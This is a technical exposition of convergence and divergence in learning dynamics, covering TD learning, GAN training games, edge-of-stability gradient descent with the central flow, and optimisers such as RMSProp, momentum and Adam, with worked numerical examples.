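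The formula does explain why an error shared by all the states shrinks slowly when $\gamma$ is near 1. Such an error contributes only to the first term, which is then small. In the three-state cycle with separate parameters, a shared error shrinks at a rate of 0.033 per unit of time, while differences between the errors shrink more than 14 times as fast. Liu and Olshevsky use this to improve the method by estimating the average value separately. They prove a convergence bound for this variant in which the penalty for a large $\gamma$ soon becomes negligible.

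The antisymmetric part is zero when the program moves from $s$ to $s'$ as often as from $s'$ to $s$. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proves that average TD learning is then exactly gradient descent on a mixture of the same two kinds of error, measured from the true values. A program that wandered round the three states with equal chances of going either way would meet this condition. The earlier example of a particle hopping round a ring depended on the same condition. Ollivier's result holds for neural networks as well as linear features, but the condition is restrictive and mainly suits navigation problems in which every move can be undone.

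Without that condition, TD learning with a nonlinear model can diverge even when the data come from the right policy. In *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026) prove convergence for networks with a single hidden layer in the limit of infinite width, with noise added to the updates and a penalty on large parameters. To define the scalar that falls during training, they freeze the targets at their present values, which turns the problem into ordinary regression, and measure how far the current regularised loss exceeds the lowest one achievable for those targets. This gap shrinks exponentially if the network approaches its current best fit faster than the changing targets can move that best fit. The noise and the penalty shift the endpoint away from the true values by an amount that they bound.

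### Divergence with the wrong data

Off-policy learning means evaluating one policy with data from another, for example from old records. The inequality above can then fail. In the standard example, a program moves from one state to another with no reward. The states have a single feature, equal to 1 in the first and 2 in the second, so their predicted values are $\theta$ and $2\theta$. If updates happen only on this move, each one changes the parameter by

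$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(0 + \gamma\cdot 2\theta - \theta)\cdot 1 = \alpha\,(2\gamma - 1)\,\theta.$$

The correct value is zero, but for any $\gamma$ above 0.5 the parameter grows, because raising the first prediction towards the second raises the second by twice as much. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it grows by 8% per step, from 10 to about 22,000 in 100 steps. A smaller learning rate only delays the divergence.

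Sutton and colleagues make this move part of a complete problem. The program goes left or right with equal probability, and the policy to be evaluated always goes right. The method ignores moves to the left and gives moves to the right double weight. When $\theta$ is 10, a move from the first state to the second raises $\theta$ by 1.6. A move right from the second state leads back to the same state and lowers $\theta$ by 0.8. Both moves are equally common, so $\theta$ diverges. The average rule has $A = -0.2$. If the program had followed the policy, it would have spent nearly all its time in the second state, where $A = +0.4$, and $\theta$ would have gone to zero.

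This rule has only one parameter, so it is gradient flow on some function. That function is $-0.1\,\theta^2$, which falls without limit as the predictions get worse. In the three-state cycle with separate parameters, the rule isn't a gradient but still learns the right answer. Whether a rule is a plain gradient is therefore a poor guide to whether it learns.

*Gradient TD* methods, one of several remedies, restore a scalar objective. The first of them, introduced in *A Convergent O(n) Temporal-difference Algorithm for Off-policy Learning*, uses gradient descent to minimise the squared length of the average TD update. In the example the average update is $0.2\,\theta$ and its square is $0.04\,\theta^2$, so descent takes $\theta$ to zero. This requires a second set of parameters with its own step size. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes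 that methods in this family also converge with nonlinear models, but that they have not been proven to reach the best solution.

Sutton and colleagues' *emphatic TD* keeps the original update but weights each state by how often the program would visit it if it switched to the policy under evaluation. In the example, the weights are 0.5 and 9.5, which changes $A$ from −0.2 to 3.4.

Unmodified TD learning is sometimes safe too. Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025), in *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*, prove that it converges if

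$$\gamma < \frac{2}{c+1}.$$

Here $c$ is the largest factor by which the two policies differ in the ratio of forward to backward moves between any two states. If the policies agree, $c = 1$ and any discount works. If $c = 1.5$, the discount must be below 0.8. The result requires that every move can happen in reverse, so it doesn't cover a policy that always goes right.

### Two players who never settle

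The earlier game with payoff $xy$, which one player tries to lower and the other to raise, follows the continuous rule $dx/dt = -y$, $dy/dt = x$. It circles forever, so it has no strict Lyapunov function. With finite simultaneous steps, the players don't even stay on the circle:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta y_k, \quad y_{k+1} = y_k + \eta x_k, \quad x_{k+1}^2 + y_{k+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x_k^2 + y_k^2).$$

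Each step follows a tangent, which always leads outside the circle. With $\eta = 0.1$, the radius grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. With $\eta = 0.01$, it grows by only 65% over the same total time. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves divergence for the version where each side has many variables, and *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) notes that the path can spiral outwards even if the steps shrink towards zero.

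These papers study the game because of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks are trained against each other. A generator produces artificial data, such as images, and a discriminator scores data to separate the artificial from the real. In a very small GAN, all the real data are zero, the generator always outputs the number $x$, and the discriminator gives any number $z$ the score $yz$, so the artificial score exceeds the real one by $xy$. Training the discriminator to increase this gap and the generator to reduce it gives the game above. The generator's output passes through the correct value, zero, twice in every circuit but never stays there.

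According to *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems*, overshooting can lead the generator in a real GAN to produce only a few kinds of output or to cycle between kinds. This is plausible, but the proofs concern much simpler payoffs. Researchers commonly test a training method on games like $xy$ before trying it on harder problems, as *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) explains.

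One remedy is to average the positions along the path. After time $T$ on a circle of radius $R$, the average is at most $2R/T$ from the centre, although the players themselves stay at distance $R$. The guarantee extends to payoffs that are bowl-shaped for the minimising player and dome-shaped for the maximising one, but GAN payoffs generally don't have this shape.

In the extragradient method, each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, then applies that gradient from the original point. In the $xy$ game, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance shrinks to about 1/145 of its starting value in 1,000 steps. The basic convergence guarantee assumes exact gradients. For noisy gradients, *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* uses a trial step longer than the actual update.

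Optimistic gradient descent avoids the second gradient computation. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) describes the method as predicting the next gradient from the last one. Each player uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the $xy$ game, the radius shrinks to about 1/160 in 1,000 steps. Both remedies have a scalar that falls, at least after any initial transient, whereas the radius grows under plain gradient steps.

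### Splitting a game into descent and rotation

The division of a matrix into symmetric and antisymmetric parts also applies to games. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, collect each player's gradient of its own loss into one vector $g$, and look at the matrix of derivatives of $g$. If the matrix is symmetric everywhere, the game is a *potential game*, and the players together perform gradient descent on a single function. If it is antisymmetric everywhere, the game is a *Hamiltonian game*, named after a formulation of classical mechanics, and the motion conserves a quantity. In the $xy$ game the matrix is

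$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the conserved quantity is $x^2 + y^2$.

Their method, *symplectic gradient adjustment*, adds a multiple of $K^\top g$ to the gradients, where $K$ is the antisymmetric part. For the $xy$ game $g = (y, -x)$, so $K^\top g = (x, y)$, which points directly away from the centre. Descending the adjusted vector gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y - \lambda x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x - \lambda y,$$

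and the radius shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. In this game, an extragradient step of size $\eta$ is the same as an adjusted step with $\lambda = \eta$. In a potential game $K$ is zero, and the adjustment does nothing.

Most games are mixtures. If we add $\tfrac12\epsilon(x^2 - y^2)$ to the payoff $xy$, the continuous flow settles for any positive $\epsilon$. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, the players settle only if $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.05, because a weaker inward pull doesn't make up for each step's overshoot.

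*A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) points out that even though the matrix can be split, the game generally can't be written as the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian one, and that the split depends on the coordinates. For games in which each player has finitely many strategies, it decomposes the game itself into a potential part and a *harmonic* part. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) describes the two extremes as fully shared and fully opposed interests. In purely harmonic games, under a standard learning rule, the players' mixtures of strategies keep returning close to where they began. Simulations in *A geometric decomposition of finite games* show this recurrence breaking down as the potential part grows.

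### Rotation as a way to keep exploring

Ran argues that a learner without outside supervision needs something like the cycling that is a nuisance in a GAN. Ran calls dynamics with no steadily falling scalar *scalar-irreducible*, and claims that they allow a system to keep switching between modes of behaviour without an external schedule. A steadily falling scalar would prevent endless switching if each switch lowered it by at least some fixed amount, because a continuous scalar has a lowest value on a bounded set of states and only finitely many such switches could happen before reaching it.

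Ran's minimal model has two layers. The fast layer is a FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a standard two-variable model of a nerve cell, which can be quiet or oscillate. The slow layer consists of two parameters, at least one of which affects whether the fast layer oscillates. A quantity called "badness" increases when the fast layer is inactive, trapped in a cycle or monotonous. When a smoothed version of badness, called stress, passes a threshold, the slow parameters start to move, partly down a stabilising potential and partly in rotation. Eventually they cross a boundary at which the fast layer changes its behaviour.

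Ran simulated three versions. Without the rotation, the fast layer switched once and then oscillated permanently, with high badness. With the rotation, it switched repeatedly and irregularly, and badness stayed lower. In the third version, the rotation ran at a constant rate regardless of badness, and the system kept switching, but more regularly.

The simulations show that a fixed set of rules can produce endless switching, but they are weaker evidence that scalar irreducibility matters. Ran presents the first version as scalar-reducible, but its fast layer oscillates forever, so only the slow layer has a strictly falling scalar, not the whole system. Ran also infers irreducibility from rotation, although TD learning on the three-state cycle rotates too and still has a falling scalar. Conversely, Ran classes the $xy$ game as scalar-reducible because its rule comes from a scalar payoff. That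 payoff rises and falls as the players circle, and if reducibility requires a scalar that falls whenever the system moves, the game is scalar-irreducible.

The model does not learn a task either. It receives no data, and badness is the only performance Ran measures. Because badness includes monotony, a system that keeps switching has an advantage by definition.

### When should we call it learning?

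An improving scalar is not enough. In the two-state example, $-\theta^2$ falls at every step as the predictions diverge, and in the game with finite steps, $-(x^2 + y^2)$ does the same. Requiring a lower bound doesn't help, because $1/(1+\theta^2)$ also falls in the first example and is never negative.

It seems better to require a measure that comes from the task and could be stated before seeing the path. Prediction error is such a measure for TD learning. In the example with one shared parameter, TD lowers the error from 3.35 to 1.90 when the parameter starts at zero, but raises it from 0.99 to 1.90 when the parameter starts at the best fit. The distance to $\theta^*$ falls in both runs, but only the first run counts as learning in any useful sense.

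The continuous $xy$ game has no strictly falling scalar and fails Flint's test for an optimising system, but its average position approaches the solution. If we store that average and use it as the output, the enlarged system learns to play the game, even though the players' current positions never improve. Whether a system learns can therefore depend on which part of its state we use as the output.

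Ran's system could be judged in the same way, by connecting the fast layer to a task and checking whether its performance over many switches improves more than that of the version with constant rotation. Without such a test, "exploring" describes the model better than "learning".

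## Gradient descent with large steps: a smooth equation for an oscillating path

In the two-player game, finite steps turned a circular path into an outward spiral. Steps that are too long can also make ordinary gradient descent on a single loss fail. Neural networks often train at the limit of workable step length, where the parameters bounce from side to side and the loss keeps rising for a while before it falls again. Training still works, and a smooth equation describes the average of the bouncing path. Along that average, the loss falls steadily.

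### Steps that overshoot

Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 Sx^2$, where $S$ measures how steeply it curves. The gradient is $Sx$, so gradient descent gives

$$x_{k+1} = (1 - \eta S)\,x_k.$$

If $\eta S$ is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before. If $\eta S$ is more than 2, each step lands further away on the other side. Gradient descent therefore converges only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$. In the regression example the curvature is 2.5, so the learning rate has to be below 0.8. With $\eta = 0.9$, the parameter goes from 0 to 3.6, then −0.9, then 4.725, and its distance from the minimum at 1.6 grows by a quarter with each step. Gradient flow moves continuously, so it can't overshoot.

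A loss with many parameters curves by different amounts in different directions. The Hessian is the matrix of its second derivatives, and the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Standard proofs that gradient descent converges assume that the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$ throughout training.

### What networks do instead

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, show how this assumption fails. In one experiment, they trained a small vision transformer, which reads an image as a sequence of patches, on 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 data set. They used all the images at every step and a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200.

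The sharpness rose as the network learned and passed 200 near step 2,900. The parameters then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the loss went up, as in the quadratic example. On a quadratic loss the parameters would have diverged, but here the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200, the oscillation died down, and the sharpness began to rise again. Near step 3,600 a second eigenvalue reached 200, and from then on the parameters oscillated in two directions. For the rest of training the loss jumped up and down from step to step but fell over the long run, so it met the improvement condition only over a long enough window.

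Researchers call this regime the edge of stability, and the rise in sharpness that leads to it progressive sharpening. Nobody has a general explanation of why sharpness tends to rise in neural networks.

Gradient flow stays close to gradient descent until the threshold, then continues into sharper regions that gradient descent cannot enter. The known bounds, like the one for regression, do not explain the close fit before the threshold, because they allow a far larger gap.

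Barrett and Dherin proposed adding $\tfrac14\eta\|\nabla L\|^2$ to the loss as a small correction to gradient flow for the length of the steps. On the quadratic loss, the modified flow shrinks $x$ at the rate $\eta S(1 + \tfrac12\eta S)$ for every positive $S$, so it never oscillates. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, it was slightly more accurate than gradient flow before the threshold but failed after it. They also mention a flow that represents oscillations with complex numbers, but it does not follow the long-term path either.

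### Why the sharpness comes back down

A loss with two parameters is enough to reproduce the recovery:

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac12\,y\,x^2 - 0.02\,y.$$

This is a valley with its floor along the line $x = 0$. The sides have curvature $y$, and the floor slopes gently down towards larger $y$, so the valley gets steeper as training proceeds. With $\eta = 0.1$, gradient descent gives

$$x_{k+1} = (1 - 0.1\,y_k)\,x_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + 0.002 - 0.05\,x_k^2.$$

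The threshold is $y = 20$. On the floor, $y$ rises by 0.002 per step. Away from the floor, the term in $x^2$ pushes $y$ down, and beyond $|x| = 0.2$ it outweighs the rise, so $y$ falls. When $y$ exceeds 20, the oscillation in $x$ grows. Once the oscillation passes 0.2, $y$ starts to fall, and when $y$ drops below 20 the oscillation shrinks. If $x$ starts at 0.1 and $y$ at 20.1, for example, the size of the oscillation varies between about 0.07 and 0.37, and $y$ varies between about 19.85 and 20.15.

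The same thing happens on any smooth loss with this kind of oscillation, an explanation that Cohen and colleagues credit to a 2023 paper by Damian, Nichani and Lee. Let $\bar w$ be the average position of the parameters over a short period, $u$ the sharpest direction there, and $x$ the present displacement along $u$. Expanding the gradient one order further than usual gives

$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + x\,S\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S.$$

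The term $xSu$ changes sign whenever $x$ does, which makes the parameters bounce across the valley. The term $\tfrac12x^2\nabla S$ points in the same direction on both sides, and a step against it lowers the sharpness. Gradient descent at the edge of stability therefore also performs gradient descent on the sharpness, and this effect is stronger when the oscillations are wider.

### Averaging out the oscillation

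To get a smooth equation, we average this gradient over the oscillation. The average of $x$ is zero, so the bouncing term disappears. The average of $x^2$ is the variance of the oscillation, $\sigma^2$, which leaves

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right].$$

The equation has $\eta$ in front because one unit of time is one step of gradient descent. It is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness that is not part of the loss.

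We still need $\sigma^2$. At the edge of stability the sharpness stays at $2/\eta$ on average, so its rate of change should be zero. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla S\cdot\nabla L + \tfrac12\sigma^2\|\nabla S\|^2\right] = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma^2 = -\frac{2\,\nabla S\cdot\nabla L}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

The equation with this value of $\sigma^2$ is the central flow for one oscillating direction. It contains no constants to fit. If the formula gives a negative number, descending the loss would lower the sharpness even without the oscillation, so $\sigma^2$ is zero and the central flow becomes gradient flow again. The same happens whenever the sharpness is below $2/\eta$. If several directions oscillate, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces $\sigma^2$, and solving a small convex optimisation problem at each moment gives this matrix.

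In the two-parameter example, $\nabla S = (0, 1)$ and $\nabla L = (0, -0.02)$ on the valley floor, so $\sigma^2 = 0.04$. This is the variance of an oscillation between −0.2 and 0.2. It is also the average of $x^2$ when the size of the oscillation varies. Over a full cycle $y$ returns to its starting value, so the reductions of $0.05x^2$ must add up to the same amount as the increases of 0.002. We can therefore predict the average without knowing the details of the cycle.

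### A loss that does fall

Putting the formula for $\sigma^2$ into the central flow gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L - \frac{\nabla S\cdot\nabla L}{\|\nabla S\|^2}\,\nabla S\right].$$

The term in brackets is the gradient without its component along $\nabla S$. The central flow is therefore a projected gradient flow, which descends the loss as directly as possible while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. When the flow reaches the boundary of the region where gradient descent is stable, it moves along that boundary.

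We can now check whether the loss falls. Because the projected gradient is at right angles to what the projection removed,

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \nabla L\cdot\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\eta}\left\|\frac{dw}{dt}\right\|^2.$$

The loss falls whenever the central flow is moving, so it is a strict Lyapunov function for that flow, but not for the gradient descent path that the flow averages. Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the central flow, however many directions are oscillating. They also prove that it falls no faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point, because the central flow can't follow the component of the gradient that would raise the sharpness.

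Describing the flow with a projection explains more than describing it as natural gradient descent under a suitable metric, because the projection shows which direction the flow cannot move in and why.

The quantity that falls is the loss at the averaged parameters, which is lower than the loss plotted during training. When the parameters oscillate in one direction, the average recorded loss exceeds the loss on the central flow by $\sigma^2/\eta$. In the two-parameter example, the central flow stops at $y = 20$ with a loss of −0.4, while gradient descent keeps oscillating with an average loss of 0.

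When the sharpness $S$ is at the threshold $2/\eta$, halving the learning rate $\eta$ makes the factor $1 - \eta S$ zero, so a single step removes the oscillation to the extent that the quadratic approximation holds. The recorded loss then drops to about its value on the central flow. The sharpness can then start rising again, because the threshold has doubled.

### How accurate is it?

Cohen and colleagues compared gradient descent with the central flow on six kinds of network. Three classified images, and the others, including a transformer, learned to sort short lists of numbers. The central flow's parameters generally stayed close to those of gradient descent, while gradient flow's moved far away from them. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations, the smoothed loss curve and the networks' outputs on individual examples. The closeness in parameters is strong evidence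 for the central flow, because many different paths could produce the same loss curve but few would stay close to gradient descent in every parameter.

The central flow matches gradient descent less closely as the learning rate increases. At very large learning rates, gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of training, which the central flow never does. The match is also worse when training produces extreme spikes, when the loss is cross-entropy (the usual choice for classification) rather than squared error, and when the network contains functions with sharp corners, such as ReLU. Sharp corners cause errors because the derivation uses third derivatives of the loss, which don't exist everywhere for such functions.

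All of these experiments used the full data set at every step. Training on random batches also pushes networks towards lower sharpness, and more strongly, but it is unclear whether any fixed equation describes the path around which the parameters then fluctuate. The central flow helps explain an optimiser but isn't a practical replacement for one, because simulating it takes much more computation than training the network. The simulation must repeatedly estimate the sharpest directions and how their curvature changes.

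### How RMSProp finds its step size

Some optimisers adjust their own step sizes. RMSProp keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divides that parameter's step by the square root of the average. It never computes the curvature of the loss, though people often say that it adapts to it.

A simplified version of the optimiser shows how it could adapt anyway. This version has one step size for the whole network and no memory, so every step has length $\eta$. Suppose it is bouncing evenly across the valley $\tfrac12Sx^2$, between $-\eta/2$ and $\eta/2$. The gradient at those points has size $S\eta/2$. The optimiser divides $\eta$ by this size and multiplies the gradient by the result, $\eta/(S\eta/2) = 2/S$. This multiplier is the largest stable learning rate for a curvature of $S$. Doubling $\eta$ doubles both the width of the bounce and the gradient, so the multiplier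 stays at $2/S$.

Cohen and colleagues show that the same is true on average when the simplified optimiser has a memory. At the edge of stability its effective learning rate is $2/S$ whatever $\eta$ is. The setting that the programmer calls the learning rate only affects how strongly the oscillations push the network towards lower sharpness. In the version without memory the variance is about $\eta^2/4$, so the central flow is approximately

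$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{2}{S}\,\nabla\left[L + \tfrac18\eta^2 S\right].$$

The quantity $L + \tfrac18\eta^2S$ falls along this path, though the loss alone may rise if the sharpness falls enough to compensate. When the method has a memory, the equation isn't a gradient flow on any obvious scalar, and Cohen and colleagues don't identify one that always falls.

The push towards lower sharpness speeds up training. Without the sharpness penalty, a version of the central flow with the same effective rate $2/S$ lowered the loss faster at first. It then entered sharper regions, where $2/S$ is small, and fell behind. A larger $\eta$ likewise slows progress early on and speeds it up later.

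Full RMSProp has a separate step size for every parameter. Let $P$ be the diagonal matrix whose entries are one divided by these step sizes, and let $H$ be the Hessian. Once the running averages have settled, the step sizes are the solution of

$$\min_P\ \operatorname{tr}(P) + \frac{1}{\eta^2}\,\nabla L^\top P^{-1}\,\nabla L \qquad \text{such that } 2P - H \text{ has no negative eigenvalues.}$$

The constraint keeps training stable. Minimising the trace of $P$ is sensible because it favours large steps. Minimising the other term, $\nabla L^\top P^{-1}\nabla L$, is harder to defend, because this term is the speed at which the loss falls. Cohen and colleagues found that step sizes chosen without it would lower the loss faster than RMSProp's own. The term has less influence as $\eta$ grows.

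RMSProp adapts its step sizes to the curvature through its own oscillations. A parameter in a steep direction bounces between large gradients, which raises the running average of its squared gradients and shortens its steps. The formula depends on these averages settling quickly compared with the movement of the parameters. In experiments, they usually did so at some point after the oscillations began, but nobody has explained why.

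### Three time scales

The derivation of the central flow assumed that one can average over the oscillation and that the sharpness stays at the threshold. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) looks for conditions under which gradient descent approaches the central flow. Shrinking the learning rate toward zero won't work, because the threshold then rises too high for the sharpness to reach, and gradient descent approaches gradient flow instead.

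Berthier instead takes a loss of the form $g + \varepsilon h$, where $g$ is a steep valley, $h$ slopes along it, and $\varepsilon$ is small. The two-parameter loss above, a simplified version of Berthier's own example, has this form with $\varepsilon = 0.02$. Its motion has three time scales:

| Motion | Steps if $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | Steps if $\varepsilon = 0.0002$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ bounces across the valley and back | 2 | 2 |
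| The oscillation grows and shrinks once | about 310 | about 3,100 |
| $y$ climbs from 10 to 20 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the time scales move further apart and the cycles of growth and shrinkage get smaller. In the limit, only the central flow remains, which is slow motion along the part of the valley floor where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. Berthier works out successive terms of the approximation without proving that the remainder is small, and so describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. The results also assume that the limiting path stays in the stable region, which is part of what one would like to explain.

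The assumption can fail, as it does for the two-parameter loss. If $y$ starts at 15, $x$ shrinks by a factor of about $10^{333}$ before $y$ reaches 20. The oscillation starts to grow once $y$ passes 20, but it is so small that $y$ gets to about 26 before the oscillation is large enough to stop it. In Berthier's simulation with a similar loss, the correction was then so violent that the parameters diverged. Adding a slight sideways slope to the valley prevents this by keeping $x$ away from zero. Berthier conjectures that the central flow always needs some disturbance of this kind, which could be a slope, noise or numerical error.

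Berthier also explains why the oscillations in a network change character during training. When only one direction is at the threshold, the slow cycles in the oscillations' size can die away or build up, depending on the shape of the valley. In neural networks they always seem to die away, for unknown reasons. When a second direction reaches the threshold, larger cycles appear and persist. Holding two eigenvalues at $2/\eta$ without the directions mixing requires balancing three numbers. An oscillation of constant size and direction in a plane has only two adjustable numbers, so in general the three can't all be balanced and the oscillation has to keep changing.

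### Following pairs of steps, and the extension to Adam

Because the parameters nearly return to where they were two steps earlier, another approach is to describe them two at a time. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, start from a function of two positions that Litman had introduced earlier that year, the edge coupling:

$$A(w, w') = L(w) + L(w') - \frac{1}{2\eta}\|w - w'\|^2.$$

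Setting the edge coupling's derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w' = w - \eta\nabla L(w)$, so one step of gradient descent leads from $w$ to $w'$. Setting its derivative with respect to $w'$ to zero means that the next step leads back to $w$. The stationary points of the edge coupling are therefore the points where gradient descent stays still and the pairs of points between which it alternates. For the two-parameter loss, $(0.2, 20)$ and $(-0.2, 20)$ form such a pair, although the loss itself isn't stationary at either point.

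Rod flow treats two successive positions as the ends of a rod and follows its midpoint and half its length and direction, $\delta$. The midpoint moves so as to lower the edge coupling while $\delta$ moves so as to raise it, which makes rod flow a continuous version of a two-player game. To a first approximation,

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = (\eta H - 2I)\,\delta,$$

so the rod grows in directions sharper than $2/\eta$ and shrinks in all others. Like the players in the earlier game, the sharpness and the length of the rod can circle each other. If the circles close exactly, as they do in the simplest approximation, no scalar can fall all the way round. Averaging over the circles as well gives the central flow, where the loss does fall. Whether training at the edge of stability has a steadily improving scalar therefore depends on how much of the motion one averages away.

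Regis and Chewi derive the central flow from the same edge coupling. They approximate the loss by a quadratic around the midpoint and treat the variance of the oscillation as a Lagrange multiplier, which is the strength of the push needed to enforce a constraint. In a small network with two directions at the threshold, they also checked that averaging the rod over about 250 steps gives nearly the same variances and covariances as the central flow.

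An earlier version of rod flow could not follow training through the threshold because it counted the slow drift of the parameters as part of the oscillation. The new version corrects this, but its rod shrinks almost to nothing during stable training, as $x$ did in the valley, so the oscillation starts too late. In real gradient descent, rounding errors keep the oscillation from becoming that small. In Regis and Chewi's experiments with 32-bit numbers, these errors were on the order of $10^{-8}$, and setting a similar minimum for the rod's length corrected the timing. The precision of the computer's arithmetic can therefore affect when a network begins to correct its sharpness.

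In tests on three kinds of image network, each trained on 5,000 pictures, rod flow and the central flow both stayed more than ten times closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. Rod flow was the most accurate on two of the networks, and the central flow was slightly better on the vision transformer. In a longer run, the errors grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the threshold.

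The same method gives equations for optimisers with momentum. If the running average of past gradients keeps a fraction $\beta$ of its old value at each step, the threshold rises to

$$\frac{2(1+\beta)}{\eta(1-\beta)},$$

or $38/\eta$ for the common choice $\beta = 0.9$. The threshold is so much higher because the gradients in a bouncing direction alternate in sign and nearly cancel in the average. Adam combines momentum with RMSProp's separate step sizes, and $38/\eta$ is also its threshold if one measures sharpness relative to those step sizes. In Regis and Chewi's experiments with standard settings, Adam's sharpness stayed within a few percent of this value. The two flows followed Adam 20 to 30 times more closely than the corresponding flow without oscillations on two networks, and about six times more closely on the third.

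### What is left of the optimiser

The central flow for gradient descent has no separate optimiser, but it still contains $\eta$. In gradient flow, $\eta$ sets only the speed, so rescaling time removes it. In the central flow, $\eta$ also sets the sharpness limit at $2/\eta$, which rescaling time cannot remove. If two runs start from the same parameters with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02, they follow nearly the same path until the sharpness reaches 100. The second run then has to turn away from regions of higher sharpness, while the first can continue into regions with a sharpness of up to 200, and the two may end with different networks. Predicting the path of training therefore requires the learning rate as well as the data, the model and the loss.

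The optimiser therefore remains in the smooth equation as a number that determines where the system can go. It is also still a separate program that you can replace or switch off, so the two-part description of the training run remains correct. But that description makes it hard to see what controls the sharpness, because the code for gradient descent never computes the sharpness and the loss function contains no threshold at $2/\eta$. The interaction between the two controls it. Steps that are too long cause oscillations, and the oscillations move the parameters to where steps of that length are safe.

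## Momentum, Adam and nested learning: optimisers that have a memory

The most common optimisers, such as Adam, store a summary of past gradients, so the state of the learning system includes numbers that the model never uses to make a prediction. Researchers at Google argue that these numbers are a small learner, and that a model and its optimiser are therefore the same kind of thing.

### One position, two futures

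The momentum method stores a velocity $v$ and keeps a fraction $\beta$ of it at each step:

$$v_{k+1} = \beta v_k - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + v_{k+1}.$$

If the steps are small and each one counts as $\sqrt{\eta}$ units of time, this becomes the equation of an object moving with friction. For the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ it is the damped oscillator, which also describes a weight on a spring:

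$$\theta'' + c\,\theta' + \theta = 0, \qquad c = \frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{\eta}}.$$

Here $\theta'$ is the velocity, $\theta''$ is the acceleration and $c$ is the damping. With $\beta = 0.95$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the damping is 0.5.

Like the regression example with momentum, the oscillator overshoots. A run that starts at rest at $\theta = 1$ reaches the minimum, $\theta = 0$, at $t = 1.88$ with a speed of 0.62 and continues to $\theta = -0.44$ before turning back. A run that starts at rest at the minimum stays there, although both runs have the same parameter and gradient at that point.

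During the first run the loss falls from 0.5 to zero, then climbs to 0.099 at $t = 3.24$. The energy, which is the loss plus half the squared velocity, is 0.5, 0.195 and 0.099 at those three moments. As in the regression example, it never rises:

$$E = \tfrac12\theta^2 + \tfrac12\theta'^2, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \theta\theta' + \theta'(-c\,\theta' - \theta) = -c\,\theta'^2.$$

The energy is not quite a strict Lyapunov function, though. At each turning point the velocity is zero, so the energy stops falling for an instant even though $\theta$ is away from the minimum. The gradient sets the parameter moving again at once, so this doesn't prevent convergence. But the theorem about natural gradient descent requires a strict Lyapunov function, which a small cross term supplies:

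$$W = E + \epsilon\,\theta\theta', \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = -(c-\epsilon)\,\theta'^2 - \epsilon c\,\theta\theta' - \epsilon\,\theta^2.$$

The right side is negative everywhere except at the origin if $\epsilon$ is between 0 and $4c/(4 + c^2)$, which is 0.47 in the example. If $c$ is below 2, we can choose $\epsilon = c/2$. The right side then equals $-cW$, so $W$ shrinks as $e^{-ct}$ with no pauses.

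We don't know where the minimum of a neural network's loss is, but we can use $\epsilon\,\nabla L\cdot\theta'$ as the cross term instead. If the loss never curves upwards by more than $M$ in any direction, and $\epsilon$ is between 0 and $4c/(4M + c^2)$, the new $W$ falls whenever the velocity or the gradient is nonzero, even if the loss isn't bowl-shaped. So in continuous time, momentum steadily improves a scalar on a large class of losses, but that scalar is $W$ rather than the loss the programmer chose.

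### What Adam stores

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad s \leftarrow \beta_2 s + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{s}}.$$

The full method also corrects for the averages starting at zero and adds a tiny constant to the denominator. Common settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. The state consists of three numbers per parameter, plus a step counter for the correction.

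These averages can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose the current gradient is 0.1. If it has been 0.1 for a long time, Adam lowers the parameter by $\eta$. If earlier gradients alternated between 1 and −1, ending with −1, then $m$ is still negative after the current gradient is included, and Adam raises the parameter by about $0.04\,\eta$.

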